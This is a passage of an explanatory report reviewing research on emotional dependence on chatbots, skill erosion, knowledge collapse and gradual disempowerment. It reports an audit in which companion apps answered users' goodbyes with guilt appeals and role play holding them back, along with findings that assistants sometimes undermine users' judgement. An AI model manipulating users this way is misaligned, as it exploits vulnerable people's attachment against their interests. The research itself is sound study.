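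The questionnaires are just as varied. Vasiliu found at least seven for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. One review of ChatGPT use might therefore count students who can't write an essay without help, while another counts people who feel lonely without their chatbot. This makes the published rates hard to interpret. In one study of Chinese adolescents, 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, but about a quarter of the original group was missing from the second survey. In a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe, 33% showed addictive patterns. We can't tell from either figure how many young people depend on a chatbot emotionally.

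### Is "AI addiction" a recognised disorder?

Neither of the two main psychiatric diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists a disorder of AI use. Both include gambling disorder. ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, while DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. Psychiatrists can therefore diagnose addiction to an activity, but the manuals cover very few activities so far.

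*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that researchers haven't shown that ChatGPT addiction exists. Its main objection is that there is too little evidence of users suffering harm or becoming unable to function. A questionnaire can find that someone often thinks about ChatGPT and would miss it, but people who love their work also think about it often and would miss it.

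Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, instead propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, partly because clinicians have seen it reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, psychotic symptoms. Their paper is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, so it gives a reason to investigate but cannot settle the dispute.

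Some users do report serious harm. According to UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, research presented at the 2026 CHI conference found that some people's addictive patterns of use were affecting their daily lives. Neuroscience News lists the symptoms they described, including chest pain, anxiety when offline, and AI conversations that replaced sleep and relationships. This is the kind of harm the critics say is missing from the evidence, but such accounts can't show how common it is or whether a person's anxiety came before the chatbot. Even so, Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a January 2026 *New York Times* report in which some clinicians said they were treating patients as if they had an addiction.

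The research doesn't yet justify a diagnosis, as the critics say, but a person can need help without having a recognised disorder. Calling the problem an addiction may also suggest the wrong remedy. The man with five virtual lovers improved after he changed the characters, and he kept using the chatbot.

### A month of daily conversations

In the most widely discussed experiment on emotional dependence, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

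Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, based on distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. After the first week, the average was only 1.45. By the end, people who had used either of the chatbot's two voices were slightly less dependent and less lonely than those who had used text, after adjustment for how long they talked each day, but the differences were at most about 0.1 points. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

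Adjusting for time is a problem because it could make text look worse than it is. The voices themselves made people talk for longer. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Someone who types to a chatbot for ten minutes a day is therefore more unusual, and perhaps more attached to it, than someone who talks to an engaging voice for that long.

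The result that made headlines was that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on it. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. A participant who quarreled with her sister in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on her loneliness. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for what happened to them during the month.

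The experiment also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

### Chatbots that try to befriend their users

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two newer trials that tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

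The researchers made the model warmer by adding a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, to its internal activity, and colder by subtracting it. The warm versions' replies included jokes, claims of feelings and experiences, and interest in the user, while the cold versions' replies were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five vector strengths and to either emotional topics or British politics. The table compares the warm and cold versions in the four-week trial. All rows except the last two use scales from 0 to 100.

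| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| Feeling understood | 10 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after the month | No difference |
| Social health after the month | No clear difference |

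Over the month, participants found the warm chatbots less engaging, but their sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking and wanting, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They counted 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that these participants liked the chatbot less over time but were sadder to leave it.

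That 23% could include people whose feelings changed only a little, because everyone was placed in one of four groups according to whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell. It also includes people who had talked to cold versions about politics. The difference between the warm and cold versions is more useful. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed signs of dependency, an increase of roughly four percentage points. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11 people.

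Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. This sadness may not indicate dependence, since people also feel sad when a good evening class ends. A better test would have been to check a month later whether participants still missed the chatbot and whether missing it interfered with their lives.

Even so, the trials are the best evidence that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, because participants were randomly assigned to different versions. The effect was strongest at moderate warmth. The warmest version put people off, perhaps because it claimed more feeling than seemed right for a machine. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 AI models for warmth and found that those released in 2025 were typically somewhat warm, not far below the level that produced the most attachment.

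### How often dependence appears in real conversations

Participants in a trial know that researchers are watching. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, an AI model read the conversations and rated them for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, making their moral judgements for them, or taking over their personal decisions. The model also rated users' attachment and dependency, which the researchers expected to make those problems more likely.

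Anthropic classified a conversation as severe attachment if the user's sense of identity had become bound up with the AI, as in "I don't know who I am without you", and as severe dependency if the user seemed unable to get through the day without it. It estimates that severe attachment occurs in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe dependency in about 1 in 2,500. Milder signs of each appeared in about 1 in 150. In one group of severe cases, users asked whether to shower or eat first, dismissed therapy or family as unhelpful, and worried about reaching their message limit.

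These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues consider a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, where about 83,000 would show severe attachment and 40,000 severe dependency. Someone who depends on a chatbot probably starts many conversations, so counting conversations instead of people would make dependence look more common than it is. But the count also misses dependent users on days when they only ask for something like a recipe.

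The ratings are also approximate. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so the AI could call a case severe when a person would call it moderate. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, so a companion app would probably have much higher rates.

Users usually took an active role. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and the assistant told them. Some asked it to write every message in a romance, including the emojis, and to say how many hours to wait before sending each one. A few came back and expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These problems were more common where there was attachment or dependency, but the study can't show that attachment or dependency caused them.

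### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Surveys are fairly consistent about who becomes dependent. In the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, anxious attachment (a tendency to fear rejection by people one is close to), treating the AI as human, and seeing it as warm, reliable and always available. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, people who had used companion chatbots before, or who trusted ChatGPT more, were more dependent at the end. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of Danish high-school students in which those who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier than those who didn't use chatbots.

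Lonely people have more reason to seek out a chatbot, so these results don't show that chatbots make people lonely. Most of the surveys questioned each person only once. A stronger study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later.

Use tended to persist and to become more personal. People who used the app intensively at first were more likely to use it for companionship later, even after the researchers controlled for how they had used it at the start. Those who were heavily engaged a year later had lower well-being and spent less time with people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that chatbots may harm well-being by displacing human contact.

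The data only weakly support that account. How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. Use and well-being were more clearly linked at the time of the second survey, but that link doesn't show which way any effect runs. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen. They also didn't model whether people who were unhappy at the start later used chatbots more.

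The estimates don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that lower human contact "mainly" explained the links with well-being. For intensity of use, the part of the link that ran through human contact was −0.02, and the rest was −0.06. The second estimate was three times as large, though it was uncertain and might be zero. More than 60% of the original participants were also missing from the second survey. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, and the statistical correction may not fully make up for this.

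Cause and effect could well run both ways. Nadia may turn to the chatbot because she knows nobody in her new city, then turn down an invitation because she already has someone to talk to. To test whether chatbot use displaces human contact, researchers have to change how much people use chatbots. Zhao and colleagues did this in the experiment that blocked AI assistants for regular ChatGPT users, and concluded that a longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. This is the most direct evidence that heavy use can displace human contact, although uneven dropout between the groups weakens it. The participants were also users of a general assistant, who may differ from people who regard a companion chatbot as a partner.

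### When the chatbot changes or disappears

Replika is a companion app whose characters could act as romantic partners. When the company removed erotic role play, users on Reddit described grief, anger and a sense of loss. According to Vasiliu's account of a study of their posts, many had turned to Replika because of loneliness, trauma or needs that their relationships didn't meet, so the change took away a way of coping.

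Vasiliu compares these reactions to withdrawal symptoms. They may be closer to grief after a bereavement or break-up, which people can feel without having been addicted, since users felt that a particular partner had changed. Some users may also have been angry simply as customers who had lost a feature they valued. The posts came from people upset enough to write, so they can't show how many others were not much bothered, or how long the distress lasted.

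The trials by Kirk and colleagues suggest that milder attachment is common. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. Some were surely just being polite, but those who said goodbye reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't.

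Distress at losing a chatbot shows that it mattered to someone, but not whether it was bad for them. The people in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues seem to have benefited on average from losing access, but the loss could have been harmful for a Replika user with nobody else to talk to.

### What people gain

Many people use chatbots for support without signs of dependence. In the survey that opened Kirk and colleagues' main trial, a third of participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 35% of more than 1,200 American psychologists had patients who used AI as an additional therapist. Most of the psychologists also worried about harms, including dependence.

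People in the trial felt better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, though this advantage shrank over the month. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that practising a difficult conversation with AI can make people more confident in the real one, and studies in which AI companions reduced chronic loneliness and improved well-being among people who already had moderate social networks. A chatbot may add to the support that people with friends already have, but people without friends may have little other support.

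Lasting benefits are harder to find in the trials. After a month of emotional conversations, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the conversations probably did no harm on average, but didn't help either. However, the participants came from the general population, so most probably had little loneliness to relieve, and the average could hide a large benefit to the few who were lonely.

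### How much is due to the product?

Product design contributes to emotional dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps. When users tried to say goodbye, five of the six responded with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or role play in which the character physically held the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement. Warmth from a chatbot can both comfort a lonely person and make them more attached, but it's hard to see what they gain from these tactics.

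But people grow attached even when a product does little to encourage it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting increased over the month with the cold versions too, and giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the more expressive voice didn't make people more dependent than plain text did. Habits can also form without a relationship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

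A chatbot's design therefore seems to affect how strongly people are drawn to it, while their circumstances have more to do with whether they come to need it. The same warm chatbot could be a pleasant distraction for someone with a full life and the only comfort for someone newly widowed. Dependence is a human adaptation, but companies can make it more or less likely, and their usual measures of success may reward them for encouraging it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings than average to conversations in which the assistant might be undermining their judgement. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on its advice against their own values. But users often feel regret only later, and many never go back to report it.

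## How do individual habits of reliance affect organisations and society?

If Marta's writing gets worse because she relies on an assistant, she suffers most of the harm herself. But reliance can also harm people who had no part in the decision. An insurer that gives its simple claims to AI saves money at once. If every insurer does the same, few trainees learn to handle claims, and in ten years the industry may be short of experts. No insurer could prevent the shortage alone, so none has much reason to try. Economists call such harm to others an externality, and it can make a choice harmful to a group even when it is sensible for everyone who makes it.

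### Where future experts come from

Beginners often learn by doing simple work for someone experienced. A junior lawyer who checks references for a partner also sees which arguments the partner drops. Much of what beginners learn this way is tacit, meaning the expert can't fully put it into words, so a manual can't replace working together.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model in which novices work for experts and learn their skills in return. If AI lets experts do more on their own, they need fewer novices. Output rises now, but less knowledge passes to the next generation, which may reduce growth later.

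*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while that of experienced workers was stable. The declines were mainly in occupations where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it. An August 2026 update put the gap at about 19%, according to Quasa's *AI’s 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026). The gap is the shortfall from where young workers' employment would have been if it had kept pace with other occupations, not the share of them who lost their jobs. If their employment would have grown from 100 to 105, for example, a 19% gap would leave it at about 85. The update does not claim that AI caused the gap, and it reports no widespread job losses across the economy.

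Nobody can yet measure how missing out on junior jobs affects expertise. People who miss out might learn the same things elsewhere, and a shortage of senior staff would appear only when their generation would normally have become senior.

### Why a firm may let its human fallback weaken

A firm has one selfish reason to keep people in practice, which is that they can take over when the AI fails. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, modelled how much practice a firm would choose to provide. The worker in their model is less productive than the AI, so involving her lowers output today. But her skill grows if she stays involved and erodes if she doesn't:

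next year's skill = s + (1 − π) · [h(φπ + γ) − γ] · (α − s)

Here, s is her skill, α is the AI's capability, and π is the chance that the AI fails. The firm chooses h, the share of the work that involves her, from 0 to 1. She learns at rate φ and forgets at rate γ.

Suppose Marta's employer handles 100 claims a year and earns $1,000 for each one it gets right. The AI can't be used for a fifth of the claims, so Marta handles those alone, and on her own she gets 60% right. On the rest, the AI gets 90% right without her and 88.5% if she is involved in all of them. The example also sets φ = 1 and γ = 0.2, and all its numbers are invented. In the first year, the firm must choose whether to involve Marta in the claims the AI can handle. In the second year it leaves her out either way, because there is no third year to prepare for.

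| | Marta left out | Marta fully involved |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first year | $84,000 | $82,800 |
| Claims out of 100 she could then get right alone | 55.2 | 64.8 |
| Revenue in the second year, if she stays | $83,040 | $84,960 |
| Total | $167,040 | $167,760 |

Involving her costs the firm $1,200 in the first year and brings in $1,920 in the second, so the firm profits if she stays. If there is an even chance that she will move to a rival, the firm can expect only $960, which is less than the cost, so it leaves her out. The two firms together would be better off if she practised, because the rival could expect the other $960, but neither will pay for it. The example ignores wages, but in the full model pay rises with skill, so the firm keeps even less of the gain.

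Better AI can have the same effect. If the AI failed on only 10% of claims in the second year, Marta's extra skill would be worth $960 to the firm even if she were certain to stay. Leaving her out of the work would then be reasonable if a failure means losing a few claims at most, but a failure in a hospital could do far more harm. More reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain. With these numbers, Marta has to be involved in half of the work to keep her skill steady when the AI fails 20% of the time, and in 80% of the work when it fails 5% of the time.

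Being able to leave can also help workers. If they prefer employers who give them hands-on work, firms may offer more of it to attract them. But in the model, firms then favour workers who are already almost as good as the AI, because the firm loses little by involving them and they gain the most from extra skill. A firm that didn't have to compete for staff would give the most practice to the least skilled, so competition may do little for beginners. In one numerical example by Singh and colleagues, two firms are identical except that only one trains its workers. The other earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) because it benefits from skills that its rival paid for.

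Singh and colleagues cite the experiments on programmers and Turkish students and the Polish colonoscopy study as reasons to include skill erosion in their model. None of these studies provides learning or forgetting rates that a firm could put into the formula. They also assume that people learn fastest when the AI fails about half the time, because people then get both examples from the AI and practice without it. Some results weaken or disappear under other assumptions about learning. The model gives a coherent explanation of why firms might neglect skills, but it doesn't estimate how many do.

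### When faster work becomes the normal pace

Suppose Marta and her four colleagues each write ten reports a week, and an AI assistant lets them write fifteen. The first to use it looks more productive than the others. Once all five use it, their manager expects fifteen reports from everyone. They might all prefer to spend one day a week writing unaided to stay in practice, but anyone who did so alone would fall behind. The sales representative whose daily quota left no time to think about AI output was already in this position.

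*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms put similar pressure on one another. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide more. The paper also predicts that people and firms will stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes automation more necessary, so expecting AI to take over a skill can help make it happen.

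Submissions to some academic conferences are rising quickly. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 papers in both 2025 and 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list then showed 1,665 submissions, even though the committee had limited each author to five. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

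These counts show that output is rising, but not that slower researchers lose jobs or that anyone's skills have declined. The race to publish also began before AI. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that young researchers were already publishing results in the smallest acceptable pieces, because the people who judge them count papers. AI makes it easier to add one more paper, so researchers judged this way now have a reason to delegate work to it. For offices like Marta's, the case for lock-in through pace still rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

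### Could shared knowledge collapse?

A programmer who fixes a rare bug can explain the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where it may help thousands of others. If she solves the problem privately with a chatbot, she gets her answer sooner, but nobody else learns from it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites one study that found less activity on Stack Overflow as people turned to AI, and another that found less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Both studies measured activity, and knowledge may have declined less, because some of the questions people stopped posting probably already had answers on Stack Overflow.

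Acemoglu and colleagues modelled how reliance on AI could erode shared knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works in general as well as the details of the patient. In the model, people who study a problem learn both, and some of the general knowledge spreads to everyone else. AI that gives good advice on the particular case gives people less reason to study, and they don't consider what others lose when they study less. Because the world changes, shared knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. As it shrinks, studying becomes less useful, so people study even less.

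The following simplified version, with invented numbers, shows when this leads to collapse. Let X be the accuracy of shared knowledge and C what people contribute to it in one period:

next X = 1 / ( 1/(X + C) + 0.1 )

The 0.1 represents how quickly knowledge goes out of date, and it keeps X below 10. Contributions of 32 hold X at 8. If AI makes people contribute 20% or 40% less at any given level of X, the outcome depends on how strongly contributions respond to X.

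| Effect of AI on contributions | Final X, if contributions are proportional to X | Final X, if contributions are proportional to X³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% lower | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 40% lower | 7.1 | 0 |

A 40% cut does limited damage under the milder response, but under the stronger one it eventually destroys all shared knowledge, because each loss discourages people from replacing what was lost.

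In the original model, shared knowledge can enter such a downward spiral only if the effort people put into learning is very sensitive to its rewards. A 10% fall in the reward would have to reduce effort by more than about a third. The model assumes this sensitivity, which nobody has measured for AI users. Acemoglu and colleagues note that required training, such as a medical degree, makes effort less sensitive. If sensitivity is below that threshold, better AI still reduces shared knowledge, but there is no tipping point.

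In the basic version of the model, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge. That no longer fits theoretical computer science, where the STOC committee says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems. In an extended version where AI does produce new knowledge, some shared knowledge always survives, although human learning can still decline. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every generation in the model consists of identical people and vanishes before the next arrives. Real generations overlap, and Robbins argues that including this would change the results about stability.

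In the model, moderately accurate AI makes people better off in the long run, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off. The Stone Center's summary for a wider audience, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), therefore suggests a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The cap would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, including medical advice, to avoid a collapse that depends on an unmeasured sensitivity. The case for better ways to share what people learn is much stronger, because in the model sharing raises welfare whether or not a collapse is possible.

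### People who check AI

Organisations often guard against AI errors by having a person approve the output. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. At Google, AI generates about three quarters of new code and engineers approve it, according to figures that Singh and colleagues cite. This safeguard works only if the reviewers can recognise a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens this ability. They describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Some become so detached from the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple problems. AI developers often train models on human feedback, so if tired reviewers approve poor work, future models may learn to produce more of it.

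Adding reviewers may not help if they all rely on the same AI tool. In a hypothetical example, two people each miss 20% of errors. If they work independently, only 4% of errors get past both. If both rely on the same AI summary and miss the same errors, 20% get through, and the organisation pays for a second check that catches nothing more.

The evidence that overseeing AI damages people's skills is weaker than the evidence that they check its work badly. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on the brain recordings from the MIT essay experiment, which can't show a loss of skill. Research on pilots and doctors supports their concern, but it studied older or narrower tools. A direct test would compare people who supervise AI agents with colleagues who still do the work by hand, measuring how well each group finds errors without AI.

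### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI seizing power. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and wages give workers money to spend. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would earn and spend less, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. A state that drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think that, in the worst case, people could no longer secure basic necessities, and humanity could die out.

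This argument doesn't depend on anyone losing a skill. Ruth, the lawyer, could keep all her skills and still lose her income and influence if AI did her job more cheaply. People could also get worse at legal research without losing either, if society still needed their work and responded to their votes. Skill loss might speed up disempowerment by making people less able to compete with AI or supervise it, but experiments on essays and fractions provide almost no evidence about disempowerment.

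That claim requires AI to replace people in nearly every role, including any new ones. It also requires governments to stop protecting people whose labour they don't need, and voters to fail to prevent this. Many countries already support pensioners who no longer work, which suggests that governments don't protect people only for their economic usefulness. But pensioners can vote, and they depend on taxes that other people pay from their wages, so their position may not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. Kulveit and colleagues give a serious argument about incentives, but its conclusion goes far beyond anything researchers have measured.

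### How theoretical computer science is adapting

STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, is trying to change what it rewards in response to AI. Researchers in this field mostly prove theorems about what computers can do and how quickly. The conference's 99-member committee worries that it may receive too many papers to discuss properly, that people unfamiliar with the field's standards may submit mediocre work, and that speakers may be unable to answer basic questions about papers that AI wrote for them.

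For the 2027 STOC conference, the committee allows authors and reviewers to use AI, but expects them to disclose how. There is a limit of five papers per author, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names so that authors have to stand behind them. The call for papers also requires every listed author to be human. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare the slides with AI, but require one of them to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor.

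The video requirement tests whether authors can explain a proof, not whether they could have found it alone. Someone could let an AI find the proof, study it for a week and give an excellent talk. That is a reasonable standard for a conference meant to help people learn from one another, and it gives authors a reason to understand what they delegate. But authors can rehearse a recorded talk or read out an explanation that AI wrote, and only one of them has to appear. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. Watching 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each would also take almost 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member.

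The committee describes its rules as experiments. It will announce its decisions on papers in February 2027, and even then it won't have a comparable group of papers that it judged under the old rules.

Hiring may matter more than conferences, because researchers submit papers partly to get jobs. In a statement quoted by Fortnow, a group of theory faculty ask hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. They also ask committees to test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand this work, for example in a blackboard talk. With the limit, a fourth recent paper would bring a candidate no advantage, which would remove one reason to produce papers as fast as everyone else. More thorough testing would give candidates a reason to spend the time they save on understanding.

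Both ideas have some precedent. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European employers and funding agencies already judge candidates on a few selected papers, though the practice is far from universal. Fortnow supports the guidelines but says other evidence is becoming less reliable. Candidates may word their AI disclosures misleadingly once committees use them to judge applicants, and many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated.

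### Do new skills replace old ones?

Many people think organisations adapt better than these worries imply. A firm that no longer needs juniors to draft documents can have them interview clients or test AI systems instead. When earlier machines took over weaving and arithmetic, people moved into other work, which was often more complex. On this view, if people become worse at drafting without AI, that can reflect a shift towards other skills, as van de Sande and colleagues suggested for colonoscopy.

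In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, accepts that AI can now solve many research problems and urges institutions in mathematics to decide quickly which activities they want people to do. Harlev argues that employers should name these activities in this year's job advertisements and give them weight when hiring, so that people have a reason to learn the new skills. Harlev doesn't report evidence that such a change has worked.

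Some evidence supports a more optimistic view. The customer-support agents who kept part of their speed during outages had learned from their AI assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that AI has advanced science, for example by helping researchers design proteins. But the agents got better at a job they already had, and neither example shows that displaced beginners find another way to become experts.

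Whether reorganisation solves the problem depends partly on whether the new jobs require the old skills. A translator who becomes an editor of AI translations still needs to know both languages. If people learn those languages mainly by translating, fewer will gain the knowledge that the editing job requires. A programmer who moves into talking to customers may not need to write code, in which case little is lost.

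A person may need five years to become expert in a new role, and by then AI may be able to do much of that role too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete for new tasks as well as old ones. The payroll figures can't yet settle the question. They show fewer young people working in exposed occupations, but not what young people are learning instead.

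## What prevents or reverses harmful dependence?

Marta can change how she uses her assistant without waiting for the insurance industry to reorganise. The assistant's developer can change how it responds, her employer can change what work she does, and a government can set rules for both. Some remedies help people catch the AI's mistakes, while others protect what people can do without it. Software that checks citations would have saved Paul, but it would not have preserved Ruth's research skills.

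### What users and teachers can do

One simple rule is to try a task before asking AI for help. Trying first gives people practice and an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who tried for longer before asking for help learned more, but they chose how long to try, so other differences between them may explain the result.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested when people should get access to AI. According to the summary in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), early access helped people who were short of time but could worsen the critical thinking of those who had enough. So trying a task before using AI probably hurts performance most just before a deadline, when people are also most tempted to skip that step. These results concern performance on the immediate task and don't show whether trying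 first preserves a skill.

Making people try first can also backfire. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to write their own response before they could see the AI's. When they no longer had to, they relied on the AI more. Their comments suggest they found the requirement too much effort and made up for it afterwards. Marta might find it easier to write one whole report a week by herself than to draft every paragraph before asking the AI for help.

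Teachers can also structure how students use AI. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which guided use of AI raised scores on an unassisted test by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use had almost no effect (0.09). But in the Esperanto trial, written advice on using ChatGPT for learning made no significant difference, so advice alone may not be enough.

*Beyond Access* (2026) compared guided AI use, unrestricted AI use and no AI in an undergraduate statistics course. On one of three quizzes, the guided group scored 23 points more than the group without AI and 16 points more than the unrestricted group, although the 16-point difference could be due to chance. The guided group also scored about 14 points more than both other groups on the final exam, but this could be due to chance too. During practice, when students could use the AI, guidance gave no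 consistent advantage, so a teacher would have missed any benefit by looking only at assisted work.

### Can people regain a lost skill?

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that relearning lists of nonsense syllables after a month took about a fifth less time than learning them had. Marta can therefore probably relearn report writing faster than she first learned it.

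Findings about nonsense syllables may not apply to insurance reports, which are very different, and there is little direct evidence about skills lost through AI use. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial can't show whether practice restored a skill the doctors had lost or whether they had never lost any. It is also unclear how much practice is enough, since Park and colleagues' forecast about doing 20% of tasks by hand came from a simulation.

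For someone who depends on a chatbot emotionally, time with other people is probably the closest equivalent to practice. The experiment that blocked AI assistants suggests that a two-week break can help ordinary users, but the man with five virtual lovers improved without giving up the chatbot.

### Tutors that withhold the answer

Developers can design assistants to give hints before answers. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes two examples, ChatGPT's Study Mode and Google Gemini's Guided Learning. Both lead students through a problem with questions and short explanations. The tutor in the Turkish experiment worked similarly, and its users avoided the loss that students with an ordinary chatbot suffered.

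Contractor and Reyes report a 2026 trial of Guided Learning by Google's LearnLM Team in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used it in half their lessons. Their students scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unassisted test than students who had only ordinary lessons. This is good evidence that students can learn with such a tool, but it doesn't show that giving hints is safer than giving answers, because no group used a chatbot that gave answers.

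The longest trial took place in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose one or two grades in each school for two school years. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics practised on the learning website Khan Academy during daily remedial sessions, and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo asked questions and gave hints, but did not supply answers. The other grades had their usual remedial sessions, often with other practice software.

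The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, averaged over all students, including those who had left the remedial sessions. The estimated gain from a full year of participation was 0.14 in the second year. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, stresses the larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Khan Academy had no part in running the trial. The 0.14 figure is a reasonable estimate of the whole programme's effect on those who took part, but it includes the effect of the practice software as well as the tutor. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without AI found gains per hour of 0.005 on average and 0.009 in classrooms that used the time most efficiently.

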